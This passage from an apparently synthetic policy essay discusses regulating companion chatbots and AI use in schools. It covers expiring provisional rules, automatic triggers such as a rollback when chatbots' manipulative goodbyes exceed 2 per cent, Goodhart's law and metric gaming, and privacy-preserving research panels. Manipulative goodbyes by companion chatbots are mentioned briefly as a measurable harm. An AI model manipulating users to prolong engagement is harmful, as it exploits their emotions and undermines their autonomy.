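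Provisional rules take effect before the evidence is complete. A ministry could require hints for one school year while it runs the exam. This would be less convenient for pupils but would lose less time if the hints work. Provisional rules can become permanent because nobody bothers to remove them. An expiry date means legislators must decide whether to renew a rule, though they can renew it without thinking. The US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act that were supposed to expire in 2005. A better clause would let a rule continue only if the ministry has published the measurements it promised.

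Triggers agreed in advance are even faster, because no committee has to meet before they take effect. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day before 3:25 p.m. A regulator could similarly require a company to return to the previous version of its companion chatbot if more than 2 per cent of the chatbot's goodbyes in a week are manipulative. Basir separates fast responses like these, such as limiting a feature, from slow ones, such as changing the policy.

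However, a trigger can't act faster than its indicator is updated. Stock exchanges record share prices every second, but nobody can measure a class's writing skill every week without disrupting the class. Triggers therefore suit manipulation, night-time use and signs of crisis, which companies can count daily. Schools have to wait for an exam to detect lost skill. That delay is tolerable if the loss is gradual and reversible, but researchers don't yet know whether either is true, which is a reason to prefer provisional rules for younger children.

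The objection is hardest to answer when the harm is both quick and irreversible. A trigger based on the number of suicides, for example, takes effect only after people have died. For harms like that, a regulator has to test the product before release and act on near misses.

### When the indicator becomes the target

People who know they will be judged by a number tend to work on improving the number rather than what it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 2018 Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" in its feed, a change it presented as good for users' well-being. The ranking gave heavy weight to comments, and Facebook's own researchers later found that angry posts did well because people argue under them.

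A companion company could respond to a limit on two-hour sessions by ending each session after 119 minutes and starting another. A school whose ranking depended on the unaided essay might drill its pupils in one kind of essay for months. This would raise their test scores and perhaps improve their writing a little.

The ministry can reduce the temptation to drill pupils for the exam by testing a random sample of them and not publishing results for individual schools, because headteachers then gain nothing from it. It can also change the type of essay every year. For companies, it could publish most of the indicators but keep a few test conversations secret and replace them regularly. If the public indicators improve while the secret tests and the exam don't, the company has probably learned to satisfy the indicators.

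None of this removes the problem entirely, since a company fined for exceeding 2 per cent has an incentive to aim for 1.9. That may be acceptable when the indicator measures the harm itself, because a company that meets a limit on manipulative goodbyes by using fewer of them has done what the public wanted. Proxies such as minutes of use are much easier to game, so they should be used to start an investigation rather than to decide a penalty.

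### Monitoring without spying

To study dependence, researchers need records that include conversations teenagers would not show their parents. A programme to protect people's minds could therefore become a more intimate form of surveillance than any government has had before.

Totals are enough for many purposes. A regulator that wants to know how many children use companions after midnight needs only a monthly total from the company, without names. It should not publish figures for very small groups, since a report that three pupils at a village school talked about self-harm would practically identify them. Delft surveyed its community without tracking individuals, partly for privacy and partly because people may feel guilty or disappointed when they see a record of their own poor well-being.

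But anonymous surveys can't show whether the same girl got worse over time, which researchers need to know to find concentrated harm. The best compromise is probably a panel of a few thousand volunteers who, with their parents if they are young, agree to let researchers link their chatbot records to yearly tests and questionnaires. Researchers could analyse the records on a secure computer without taking copies away, and the law could bar police, schools and advertisers from using them.

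Volunteers may differ from other users, and the most dependent teenagers may be the least willing to join. Researchers can estimate part of that bias by comparing the panel's hours of use with the companies' totals for all users. Members should be free to leave and have their records deleted, even though those who leave may be the people researchers most need to study.
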